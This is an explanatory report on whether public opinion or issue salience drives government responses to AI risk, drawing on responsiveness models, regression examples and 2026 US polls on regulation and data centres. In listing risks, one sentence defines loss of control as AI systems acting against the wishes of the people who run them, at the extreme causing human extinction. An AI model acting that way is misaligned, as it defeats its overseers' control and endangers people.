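# Whether Public Opinion or Issue Salience Drives Government Responses to AI Risk

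## What public opinion, issue salience and responsiveness mean

Public opinion on an issue is whether people want government to do more, less or the same about it. Issue salience is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of what they want done. Political scientists study the two together because a voter can hold a firm view on an issue but ignore it when voting, and an elected government that knows this may feel free to disregard that view. In many democracies, for example, most people want stricter rules for artificial intelligence (AI), but most voters rank it well below the cost of living.

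Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an American poll from October 2026 in which 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Navigator leans Democratic, but 61% of the Republicans in its sample also wanted more regulation. When respondents chose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, only 21% included AI, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living and 44% for jobs and the economy. A senator could see these results as a reason to support regulation, since two-thirds of respondents wanted more of it, or as permission to do nothing, since four in five did not choose AI as one of their five issues.

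### Opinion and salience

Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, writes opinion and salience down as separate quantities. The starting point is a standard model of how satisfied a person is with a politician, across several issues:

U = a + B × Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|ˣ + u

For each issue j, S is the person's opinion (the policy they want), Q is the politician's position, and the bars enclose the distance between them. B is negative because distance lowers satisfaction. The exponent x allows large distances to lower it more than proportionately, a is a starting level, and u covers everything else that affects the person's judgement. The weight b is salience, or how much the issue counts to the person. Salience is relative because each person's weights add up to 1, so someone who comes to care more about AI must care less about something else.

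In this model, wanting "more" regulation means S lies above Q, so a person's answer depends on current policy as well as on their own views. If a government tightens its rules, the share of people who want more can fall even though nobody has changed their mind.

The model easily accommodates a person who wants far stricter rules but gives AI a weight near zero. Someone who cares intensely but does not know what to ask for fits less well, because Wlezien defines an important issue as one that people both care about and hold meaningful opinions on. Such people do exist, so the table below includes a cell for them.

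| | Cares a lot about AI | Cares little about AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a settled view** | A translator who has lost clients to AI, wants limits on it and will vote accordingly | A retired man who tells a pollster he wants stricter rules and does not think of it again |
| **Has no settled view** | A mother worried by her son's attachment to a chatbot, unsure whether she wants a ban, age checks or better teaching | Someone who has hardly thought about AI and answers "don't know" |

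A mother worried about AI puts pressure on a government to act, but not to adopt a particular policy. She may reward a minister for any of several quite different measures. People can also firmly support a principle, such as regulating AI, without having settled views on how to carry it out. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes American and British publics who broadly support regulation but trust neither technology companies nor governments to do it well on their own.

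Pollsters can ask about opinion directly, but researchers have no universally accepted way to measure salience, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. They usually use the most-important-problem question, which Gallup (2026) words as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, without a list to choose from, and may name more than one problem.

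Wlezien objects that a problem and an important issue are different things. An issue is a problem to the extent that people are not getting what they want, which is the distance |S − Q|. An important problem is that distance multiplied by the weight b, and a person's most important problem is the issue with the largest product. Suppose a voter gives the cost of living a weight of 0.6, health care 0.3 and AI 0.1. On a ten-point scale, she is 4 points away from what she wants on the cost of living, 2 points on health care and 9 points on AI. The products (with x set to 1) are 2.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so she names the cost of living. If prices then settle and her distance on the cost of living shrinks to 1, its product drops to 0.6 and AI, still at 0.9, becomes her most important problem. The weight she gives AI, the rules she wants and the government's policy have not changed.

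Rewording the question does not solve this problem. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers about the most important "issue" with answers about the most important "problem" and found them nearly alike. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, notes that people may name either the issue that matters most to them or the one they think is at the top of the national agenda. A jump in the number of people who answer "AI" could therefore reflect a month of heavy news coverage rather than greater personal concern. The 21% from Navigator Research is also not comparable with a percentage from Gallup's open question, because Navigator's respondents had five choices.

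### Responsiveness and its stages

Policy responsiveness is change in what government does that results from change in what the public wants or cares about. Policy that matches majority opinion is not necessarily responsive, because a government may have written AI rules that suit most voters in order to please an industry, keep pace with a neighbouring country or act on a minister's own conviction. Even when policy changes after opinion does, another event may have caused both changes. For example, a cyberattack by AI agents could frighten voters and ministers in the same week. Influence can also run the other way, as when a prime minister's speeches about AI make people worry about it.

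"What government does" is also several things, which differ in cost and in who has to agree.

1. **Attention.** Politicians give speeches, hold hearings, put questions to ministers and post on social media. A single member can do most of this in an afternoon, and nobody can block it.
2. **Proposal.** A legislator introduces a bill, or a department publishes a draft rule. This takes drafting work and a willing sponsor, but no majority.
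3. **Adopted policy.** A legislature passes a law, or an executive issues a regulation, signs an order or commits money. Political scientists call this policy output. Opponents, including the firms that would bear the costs, have their best chance to stop a measure here.
4. **Enforcement.** An agency inspects, fines or sues. It needs staff, money and legal powers, and it does most of its work after the news has moved on.

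In early October 2026, the United States was at different points on this list depending on what one counted. Candidates from both parties were calling for a pause in building data centres, the large computing sites that run AI. Yet Congress had failed to agree on a law to restrain AI, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. President Trump had announced that six leading developers had accepted voluntary safety principles, with no stated consequences for breaking them. This deal is more than a speech, but it does not count as policy output because it is not a law, regulation, order or item of spending.

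Any claim that governments "respond" to the public on AI is incomplete unless it specifies the stage, because a finding about one stage does not show what happens at another. If legislators talk more about AI once their voters start to worry, they may or may not go on to vote differently, and they can even use speeches as a substitute for votes. Similarly, a country with no new AI law may have a parliament halfway through passing a long bill that voters demanded.

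### What "AI risk" covers

The claim should also name the risk, because people in this debate use "AI risk" to mean several things. These include job losses from automation; harm to children, including suicides after long conversations with chatbots; and the effects of data centres, which make noise, use a lot of power and can raise neighbours' electricity bills. The term also covers misuse, in which people use AI for scams, cyberattacks or weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them and, at the extreme, cause human extinction.

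Someone can want strict limits on one AI risk and be indifferent to another. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed for this in a 2018 survey by asking about 13 separate challenges, including data privacy, biased hiring software and autonomous weapons. Each respondent saw five at random and rated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it. Respondents gave less importance to an AI failure that would kill a tenth or more of humanity than to AI systems that act against their users' values. Zhang and Dafoe infer that people rated the catastrophe lower because they thought it improbable. A low importance score for loss of control may therefore reflect how likely people think it is, as well as how much they think it matters.

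In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also separate concerns about jobs and children from concerns about extinction. They are advocates who want to mobilise the public, and they argue that people engage more readily with harms they can picture in their own lives. Concerns about jobs can be divided further. Dreksler and colleagues report that more people worry about AI's effect on employment in general than about its effect on their own livelihoods.

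Data centres are the clearest case of one part of the AI issue behaving differently from the whole. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quoted a Republican pollster who put AI last among the things that drove votes, at 1%, although opponents of data centres had just won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. On the eve of the vote, 42% of registered voters in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) called limits on data-centre construction very important or the most important issue. Some of that gap comes from the questions, since a person can rate any number of issues as very important but can rank only one first. Some may also come from residents who object to the noise and the electricity bill but don't think of their complaint as being about AI.

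An issue frame is the aspect of an issue that people focus on when they discuss it, which is different from a part of the risk. The same proposal can be discussed under several frames. When reporters ask why the government has not set limits on AI, Trump often answers that American firms would fall behind Chinese ones, which turns a question about safety into one about national competition.

### Coefficients, significance and interactions

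Many of the tests in this field are regressions, which fit an equation that predicts one quantity from others. For example, a researcher might predict the number of AI laws each of the fifty American states adopts in a year from the percentage of its residents who want stricter rules. The coefficient on opinion is the number of extra laws associated with each extra percentage point of support. A coefficient of 0.05 would mean that ten more points of support go with half a law more. If the equation also includes each state's wealth, the coefficient describes the difference between equally wealthy states. It is still an association. Whether it is evidence that opinion caused the laws depends on the study's design, above all on whether the study establishes which came first and accounts for what else could explain both.

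With only fifty states, some relationship will appear by chance. Researchers check for this with the p-value, which is the probability of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one in the data if the true coefficient were zero. They conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A significant difference can still be small. In the survey by Zhang and Dafoe, respondents thought most AI problems were more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States, and most of these differences were significant but small. A study of a dozen countries may miss a real effect, so an insignificant coefficient does not prove that there is no effect.

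An interaction term is the product of two variables, and researchers add it to a regression to test whether the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Wlezien's important problem is also a product, distance times weight, so it is zero if either is zero. In the imaginary study of states, the researcher could add the percentage of residents who name AI as a top issue, and the product of that percentage and the opinion figure. Suppose the coefficient on opinion is 0.01 and the coefficient on the product is 0.002. Where 5% of residents name AI, one more point of support is associated with 0.01 + (0.002 × 5) = 0.02 extra laws. Where 40% name it, one more point is associated with 0.01 + (0.002 × 40) = 0.09 extra laws.

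These coefficients are commonly misread in two ways. When the equation includes the product of opinion and salience, the coefficient on opinion alone (0.01 here) applies only where salience is zero, so a tiny value does not mean that opinion has no effect at other levels of salience. When the equation leaves out the product, positive coefficients on opinion and salience show that each is associated with more laws, but not whether one strengthens the effect of the other.

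The evidence has to show whether adopted policy changes because more people want stricter rules on some part of AI risk, or because people come to care more about it. It also has to show whether the effect of what people want depends on how much they care.

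## Three accounts of responsiveness and the predictions that separate them

Political scientists have three broad accounts of what drives government action. In the opinion-plus-salience account, public opinion sets the direction of policy and salience determines how strongly government follows that opinion. In the salience-only account, attention to an issue produces government action whether or not the action matches what the public wants. In the organised-interest account, firms, lobbies and officials decide policy, especially when few voters are paying attention. All three could explain why a country passes a strict AI law after a year of alarming news, so testing them requires precise predictions that differ between the accounts.

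### Opinion as direction, salience as strength

*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) describes two routes by which a change in American opinion can change policy. Voters may elect different politicians, or politicians already in office may change course because of what they think current opinion implies for their next election. The second route is called rational anticipation. The paper measures opinion as the electorate's general policy preference, so its results do not show how politicians treat opinion on a single issue such as AI.

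Which route matters more seems to differ from place to place. *Policy Accommodation versus Electoral Turnover* compares a yearly measure of the British public's mood from 1945 to 2015, built from 287 survey questions, with non-military government spending. Spending followed the party in power and did not respond directly to mood. A shift in mood did eventually bring a change of government, but this could take a very long time if voters doubted the opposition's competence. Political Science Now's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* summarises work by Caughey and Warshaw on American states, who found by contrast, over eight decades of data, that the liberalism of a state's public predicted later changes in the state's policy. Changes of party control explained only a fraction of this, which suggests that politicians in office were also adjusting, though in small steps that took many years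 to add up.

The difference matters for AI because so few Americans based their vote on it in November 2026. If opinion affected policy only through elections, opinion on AI would have almost no effect. Legislators could still respond to it in anticipation, if they expect the issue to decide votes later.

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, added the public's reaction to what government does. People rarely have an exact level of policy in mind, but they can say whether they want more or less than they are getting. Once government supplies more, fewer people should ask for more, just as a thermostat shuts off the heat when the room is warm enough. Wlezien tested this with a national American survey that asked whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on defence, welfare, health, education, the environment and big cities. Net support for more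 spending was the share answering "too little" minus the share answering "too much". Wlezien found that when Congress appropriated more for defence, net support for more defence spending fell, and that the same reaction held across the five social programmes taken together.

Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, write the model as two equations, given here with slightly simpler symbols:

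Rₜ = P*ₜ − Pₜ

ΔPₜ = a + β·Rₜ₋₁ + γ·Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

In the equation for the public, P* is the level of policy people prefer, P is the level they have, and R, the relative preference, is the gap between them. Pollsters almost never observe P*, but they can measure R by asking whether people want more or less. In the equation for the government, ΔP is the change in policy in year t. R comes from the year before because governments settle most of a budget during the previous fiscal year. Z covers other influences, such as the party in power, and u is everything else. If β is greater than zero, policy follows opinion.

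Soroka and Wlezien add salience in a footnote, by multiplying it with the relative preference:

ΔPₜ = a + β·Sₜ₋₁·Rₜ₋₁ + γ·Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

S now stands for salience and runs from 0 to 1. (In Wlezien's satisfaction formula, earlier, the same letter stood for the policy a person wants.)

Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10, the public prefers 8 and the country has 3, so R is 5. If β is 0.4 and we ignore the other terms, then at the maximum salience of 1, rules tighten by 2 points in the first year and 1.2 in the next, and after ten years the gap has almost closed. At a salience of 0.1, rules tighten by 0.2 points in the first year, and after ten years the public still wants them to be 3.3 points stricter. The model therefore predicts a large, steady majority for "more" on an issue that few people care much about.

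The public's half of the model may also work badly for AI. Wlezien expected the thermostat to operate where policy is clearly defined and salient, since people cannot react to a change they have not noticed. Soroka and Wlezien add that federal systems make policy harder to follow, because several governments act at once and voters lose track of what "government" is doing. Where the parties regularly oppose each other, people can infer the direction of policy from who holds the White House, but this may help less on AI because majorities of both Republicans and Democrats want more regulation. An American who has not heard about a new state chatbot law may keep telling pollsters that government should do more.

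The evidence for this account is broad, though most of it concerns government spending. In their later book *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien studied spending in 19 policy areas across the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. They found that the public adjusted to policy and policymakers responded to the public, and that the strength of both responses varied with the salience of the area and the design of institutions. Budgets suit such tests because legislatures set them every year in a common unit, but there is no equally good unit for the strictness of an AI law.

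Burstein, a sociologist, reached a similar conclusion about salience by coding the effects reported in published studies. Opinion had a substantial effect on policy, which was larger on salient issues and remained strong when researchers accounted for political organisations and elites. Burstein has since become more cautious about generalising such results. In Faculti's *The Influence of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2022), Burstein suggests that researchers have learned about the policy process mostly from a small and unrepresentative sample of issues. *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* discusses salience as one source of this bias. Pollsters tend to ask about issues already in the news, so the studies probably overstate how closely government follows opinion on other issues, which until recently included AI regulation.

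### Attention without a direction

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that politicians receive more information from agencies, lobbyists, think tanks and constituents than they have time to consider. A problem that nobody in Congress is attending to cannot lead to a major law, however many people would like one. When Congress does take up the problem, policy may change sharply, because years of neglect have left existing policy out of step with current conditions. The size of the response is therefore not consistently related to the size of the problem.

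Jones and Baumgartner compared Gallup's most-important-problem answers with congressional hearings from 1946 to 1998 to test whether Congress attends to the same issues as the public. The two were significantly correlated on 10 of 16 issues, most strongly on the economy, where the correlation was 0.80. The link between public concern and laws was weaker, reaching significance on 7 of the 16. There was no link between public concern and hearings on several issues that committees and specialised interests normally handle among themselves, including agriculture, transport, housing, and science and technology, which would have included AI for most of its history.

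They also used regressions to estimate how salience and general liberal or conservative opinion each affected the number of hearings. Congress held more hearings on the economy when more people named it the top problem, and general opinion had no detectable effect. Hearings on crime instead increased after the public turned conservative, with no detectable effect of salience. Neither variable had a clear effect on welfare hearings. Each regression has only a few dozen yearly observations, and none includes the product of opinion and salience, so they cannot show whether one strengthens the effect of the other. The results are evidence, though, against the claim that salience alone explains attention on every issue.

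The "salience-only" account simplifies what Jones and Baumgartner argue. They hold that attention is necessary for action but is a poor guide to which solution politicians will choose. Their example is the McCarthy era, when Congress held many hearings on civil liberties in order to restrict them. AI advocates and reporters usually have a cruder account in mind, in which politicians will regulate AI once people worry about it.

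Attention to AI also depends on what else is happening. In 1983, 83% of answers to Gallup's question concerned either the economy or national security, leaving little room for other issues. Jones and Baumgartner found that when public concern about defence fell, Congress gave more time to a cluster of domestic issues. Hearings on AI could therefore increase in a year with few foreign crises, even if worry about AI did not.

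The influence of public attention on government depends on the stage of policymaking. In *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, Bevan and Jennings compared the public's priorities with executive speeches, laws and budgets in the United States and the United Kingdom from 1951 to 2003. Speeches followed those priorities more closely than laws and budgets did. Bevan and Jennings attribute this to laws and budgets being harder to change.

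### Firms and officials when few are watching

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why business often gets its way without open conflict. It examines rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which matter greatly to managers but interest few other people. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because they had expertise that legislators lacked, and because governments often left the details to informal groups in which managers sat. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. Once voters start to follow an issue, a politician can gain by opposing business, and expertise counts for less. On this view, salience matters mainly because it reduces firms' influence.

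The public may pay attention to an issue without agreeing on what the government should do. *Why does public opinion sometimes but not always affect policy making*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, describes research on education policy that separates two kinds of salient issue. When most people agree, politicians receive a loud and clear signal and have to respond for electoral reasons. When people are divided about the direction of reform, public opinion can push an issue up the agenda, but the governing parties decide what happens to it. The researchers call this "loud but noisy politics". Public opinion on AI may be loud and clear about whether to regulate but noisy about how.

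Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, offer the best-known statistical case for the organised-interest account. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years. They then used one equation to estimate the effects of support among middle-income people, support among the affluent, and the positions of organised interest groups. Affluent people and interest groups had substantial effects, while middle-income people had almost none.

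Critics have focused on how seldom income groups disagree. Soroka noted in 2008 that one group's opinion can have a different effect from another's only where the groups want significantly different things. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the proposals Gilens and Page had used and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten. On the rest, the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle class. Researchers using a similar design nevertheless found that policy also leans towards the affluent in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, so the pattern is not unique to the United States.

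Gilens and Page left salience out of their analysis. If opinion matters only on issues people care about, its average effect across nearly 1,800 proposals, many of them obscure, could be near zero even if it matters a good deal on the prominent ones. Burstein's point about samples weakens this explanation, since the proposals pollsters ask about are already better known than most. The dispute also concerns income groups, but on AI the more important division is probably between the companies that build it and almost everyone else.

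### One equation for the three accounts

A researcher can write all of this as one regression:

y = b₀ + b₁·O + b₂·S + b₃·O·S

Here y is net new regulation, the measures that tighten the rules on AI minus those that loosen them. O is net support, the share of people who want more regulation minus the share who want less. S is salience, from 0 to 1. The last term is an interaction, so one more unit of salience changes y by b₂ + b₃·O.

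| Account | b₁ (opinion) | b₂ (salience) | b₃ (opinion × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion-plus-salience | Zero or positive | Zero | Positive |
| Salience-only | Zero | Positive | Zero |
| Organised-interest, strict form | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Organised-interest, quiet politics | Near zero | Positive if firms oppose regulation | Positive |

In the strict organised-interest account, neither opinion nor salience matters, so all three coefficients are zero once the equation includes what firms want. In the quiet-politics account, the weight on firms' preferences shrinks as salience grows. If firms oppose regulation, greater salience favours regulation by weakening firms and giving voters influence.

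The table holds only if O is zero where the public is evenly split. Researchers often use the plain percentage in favour, which changes the coefficients but not the facts. If everyone has a view and p is the share in favour, then O = 2p − 1, and the formula y = 10·O·S becomes y = 20·p·S − 10·S. Public attention still strengthens whichever side has the majority, but b₂ is now −10, which could be misread as evidence that attention reduces regulation.

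In a simple version of the opinion-plus-salience account (A), the government tightens rules by y = 10·O·S, where O is net public support for regulation and S is salience. In a simple version of the salience-only account (B), y = 6·S. If O is 0.6, a little above the 0.54 implied by Navigator's US poll (66% minus 12%), both accounts predict y = 6·S at every level of salience. If O is −0.2, so that opponents of regulation outnumber supporters by twenty points, account A predicts y = −2·S, which means the rules loosen as people pay more attention, while account B still predicts y = 6·S.

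Account C is quiet politics. Suppose firms want looser rules and get two measures' worth of loosening when salience is zero. Their influence falls to zero as salience rises to 1, while voters' influence grows as in account A. The formula is y = −2·(1 − S) + 10·O·S.

| Salience | A, O = 0.6 | B, O = 0.6 | C, O = 0.6 | A, O = −0.2 | B, O = −0.2 | C, O = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
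| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −2 | 6 | −2 |

With opinion at 0.6, regulation rises with salience in all three accounts. Account C starts lower, but in real data a low starting point would be weak evidence of lobbying, because the constant b₀ also includes the effects of the party in power, the constitution and everything else the equation omits. With opinion at −0.2, regulation falls with salience in A and rises in B. It stays flat in C because the firms and the majority want the same thing.

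Where opinion on AI is lopsided and stable, a link between salience and action cannot distinguish the accounts. If O stays at 0.6, the regression can estimate only one slope for salience, equal to b₂ + 0.6·b₃. A slope of 6 fits b₂ = 0 with b₃ = 10, b₂ = 6 with b₃ = 0, or a mixture such as b₂ = 3 with b₃ = 5. More years of the same data would not help, and small movements in opinion would hardly help. If O falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while S is 0.2, account A predicts 1 new measure instead of 1.2, a difference too small for any study of AI laws to detect.

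Several kinds of variation could separate the accounts:

- Proposals about AI that the public opposes. If attention to an unpopular measure, such as a ban on state AI laws, makes it less likely to pass, salience is not simply producing action.
- Differences in opinion between countries, states or parts of the AI issue, as long as some of them have majorities on opposite sides or margins of very different size.
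- A change in opinion over time, especially the thermostatic kind. If a government passes a strict law and net support for more regulation falls towards zero, later bursts of attention should add little under account A and as much as before under account B.
- Rises in salience that have nothing to do with the risk itself, such as a scandal about an AI executive's private life. A serious AI accident could prompt ministers to act even if no voter heard of it.
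- Cases where firms disagree with each other or want regulation themselves, which would show whether policy follows the firms or the voters.
- Experiments in which researchers change opinion and salience separately, for randomly chosen people.

Researchers have fitted versions of this equation to climate policy across countries, where opinion varies more than it does on AI.

National averages can also hide which people care most about an issue. Wlezien, in *On Policy Responsiveness* (2026), points out that people who put all their weight on one issue often hold extreme views, so a politician who follows voters may still go against the majority. Suppose 80% of people want AI rules and give the issue a weight of 0.05, while 20% oppose them and give it a weight of 0.5. If support counts as +1 and opposition as −1, average opinion is 0.6 and average salience is 0.14, so their product is positive.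 But if each person's view is multiplied by their own weight, the total is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06, which favors the opponents.

### Whether advocates should raise salience

People who want AI rules disagree about whether to make AI a bigger political issue. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues against it in *Seductive Salience* (2026). He argues that AI's effects are hard to see, because its benefits are spread thinly through the economy and some of its gravest risks may give little warning, so the public will judge AI by whatever story is easiest to tell. Once job losses become salient, people will blame AI for unemployment from any cause. Politicians will then attach AI to their existing causes, as Senator Bernie Sanders did when he called for a pause in AI development as part of a longer fight against corporate power. The fate of an AI bill would depend on prices, jobs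 and the popularity of its sponsors, and very little on its quality.

Leicht concludes that advocates should keep policies that need precision, such as regulation of the most advanced models and international treaties, away from public attention. For issues that are bound to become salient, chiefly jobs, they should prepare workable proposals before politicians look for them. Leicht acknowledges the obvious democratic cost of this approach, but answers that elected representatives may reasonably try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result.

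The reply is that industry wins by default when the issue lacks salience. Companies do not want rules and can spend heavily to prevent them, as AI firms have done with campaign money, so only voters who care can outweigh them. This argument turns the quiet politics account into advice. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a post on an AI safety forum, calls low salience the bottleneck and recommends stressing the harms people feel most directly, such as job loss and surveillance. Its case is limited, though, because it treats public opinion mainly as a constraint. Hostile voters can stop a data centre, encourage a state attorney general to investigate, or make a company more careful, but they rarely design laws.

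The two sides agree that salience can block policies. Leicht credits it with defeating proposals in Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws, which united groups as different as Nashville artists and people who fear that AI will end humanity. These groups opposed the moratorium together but had little agreement on what to ask for instead. Local votes on data centres in November 2026 fit the same pattern. Residents cared, the question was simple, and opponents of the data centres won nearly everywhere.

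Research on how policy changes over time supports Leicht's claim about volatility. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes governments that make many small adjustments and occasionally depart radically from the past, and Jones and Baumgartner connect the large departures to shifts in attention. In the regression, volatility would appear as larger errors at high salience, with two countries that have the same opinion and attention ending up with very different laws. Leicht's proposed remedy fits this research less well. Jones and Baumgartner argue that policy errors build up while an issue stays with specialists, and that the later jump is partly a correction. If insiders kept an AI policy quiet for five years, the jump could be larger when the public noticed. Jones and Baumgartner also describe leaving policy to such specialists as government by the self-interested.

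Whether salience detaches policy from its merits probably depends on how settled opinion is. Under the opinion-plus-salience account, attention strengthens whatever people want. If they want an outcome that a legislator can deliver in one step, such as refusing a building permit, more attention should bring policy closer to it. If they want "regulation" but have no view on licensing, audits or liability, attention strengthens only the demand to do something, and politicians decide the details. Leicht's warning therefore applies more to technical rules on advanced models than to simple prohibitions.

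The claim that industry wins by default is too strong if it means that nothing passes quietly. Legislatures adopt many rules that few voters hear about, and Leicht expects AI companies to accept some of them because they fear harsher ones later. But companies would have no reason to compromise if they thought the public would never care, so the quiet strategy depends on somebody, perhaps the campaigners Leicht criticises, keeping the threat of future salience believable. A clear test would be a binding AI rule that passed despite company opposition while few voters were watching. The voluntary principles that President Trump announced do not meet this test because they are not binding.

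## Survey evidence: support for AI regulation and the importance voters give it

American pollsters asked about AI many times in the months before the November 2026 midterm elections. Some of their questions measure opinion (O in the regression above) and others measure salience (S). Most of the opinion questions produced large majorities for stricter rules. Results from the salience questions vary much more, with the share of Americans who treat AI as important ranging from 1% to 77% depending on the wording.

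### What voters want

In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 4,506 American adults, including 3,526 registered voters, conducted over six days ending on 5 October 2026, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. Majorities also thought that the Trump administration (57%) and Congress (54%) were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

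Nearly three-quarters of voters in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wants stricter guardrails on AI development, according to *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, a report by the Connecticut public radio station WSHU. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted from 15 to 18 May, 80% said that regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Slightly more of the Fox News respondents gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI (54%) than gave the same to the federal government (51%), so some people who want AI regulated may have in mind companies regulating themselves.

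The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, asks about particular measures. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) surveyed 2,509 adults nationally in February 2026, then 19,564 more in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts in May and June. The national results were:

| Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
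| Label deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| Ban deepfakes in political campaigns | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Create a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | 80% | 85% | 79% |
| Ban autonomous weapons by treaty | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| Make AI programs pass a government test before they take critical decisions, such as on loans or hiring | 78% | 82% | 78% |
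| Regulate large-scale AI programs by treaty | 77% | 82% | 78% |
| Let the government audit programs that already take such decisions | 74% | 77% | 73% |

The group explains each proposal to respondents before asking for their view, so these figures measure support after a short briefing, which may differ from support without one. It also chose policies that majorities in both parties had supported in earlier surveys, so the table probably leaves out AI proposals that divide the parties.

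Polls that worded the question differently found similar results. In an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The polls also differed in method and sponsor. Fox News, a conservative channel, reached most of its respondents by telephone, while Ipsos worked online, and another sponsor, Navigator, leans Democratic. One unusual sample or one sponsor's interests could not easily explain a majority that all of them found.

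### How settled those views are

Majority support for international cooperation on AI is less reliable when the question offers an alternative. In May, Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently, and voters split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Republicans preferring to act independently. Yet in February, 78% of Republicans told the Program for Public Consultation that they favoured working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. Opinion may have moved a little between the two polls, but the difference between the questions explains more of the gap. Respondents could approve of a treaty without giving anything up, whereas Fox's respondents had to choose between cooperation and national independence.

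Something similar happened in November 2025, during the debate over whether federal law should override state AI laws. TechNet, a technology industry association, polled 1,978 registered voters and reported that 69% thought a single national standard was important so that AI start-ups could compete with bigger companies (TechNet, 2025). Two days after that poll closed, YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults whether they would support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws. The two most popular of the five answer options together drew only 50%. A national standard would normally block state laws, so the two polls asked about much the same policy, but TechNet's question mentioned the benefit to start-ups and left out the states' loss of authority.

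People without a settled view tend to base their survey answers on whatever the question brings to mind, so a single phrase can change the answers of a large share of them. Several results suggest that many Americans lack settled views on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults in July and found that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. Some of them may know what they want and dislike what both parties offer, but others probably don't know clearly where the parties stand. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked 8,559 people about the long-term impact of AI on society, and 29% were not sure.

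Polls give a fairly reliable measure of net support for "more regulation", but a less reliable one for most specific measures. A lobby that wants to show a legislator majority support for its position on federal preemption can probably find a question wording that produces it.

### Data centres

Opinion on data centres looks firmer. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their local area in a May 2026 Gallup poll, including 48% who opposed it strongly. Nearly three-quarters of voters gave a similar answer in a September Quinnipiac poll, including 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans. Quinnipiac's analyst attributed the opposition to worries about the environment, noise and energy use.

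Support falls when the question is about the country as a whole. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters backed limits on building data centres, but only 43% of Republicans did. When Quinnipiac asked about a data centre in their own community, 55% of Republicans opposed it. Some Republicans evidently don't want a data centre nearby but don't want the government to restrict them everywhere either. A politician who treats local opposition as support for a national pause would overestimate support for the pause.

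Pew Research Center (2026) asked in October how voters feel about political leaders who support building data centres near them. It found that 61% disliked such leaders (43% "a lot") and 8% liked them (3% a lot). Among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders, 14% liked them and 42% did neither. This question gives better evidence of electoral risk than one about policy alone, because it concerns the politician as well as the data centre. It still doesn't show how people would vote, since a voter can dislike a senator's position on data centres and re-elect the senator for other reasons.

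### Six ways of asking how much AI matters

AI gets its lowest score on Gallup's most-important-problem question. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no row for AI. In October 2026, 1% of respondents named the closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", while 17% named the cost of living. Between January and July, the technology category was at 1% in April and below 0.5% in every other month. In a sample of 1,200 people, 1% is about 12 of them. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may have answered "unemployment", but only 1% gave that answer in July, so counting all of them as worried about AI would change little.

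A low score on this question does not show that politicians can ignore an issue. In July, 1% of respondents named abortion and fewer than half a percent named guns, yet American politicians have fought over both for decades. People name the one or two things that come to mind first, and in 2026 those were usually the government, prices or immigration.

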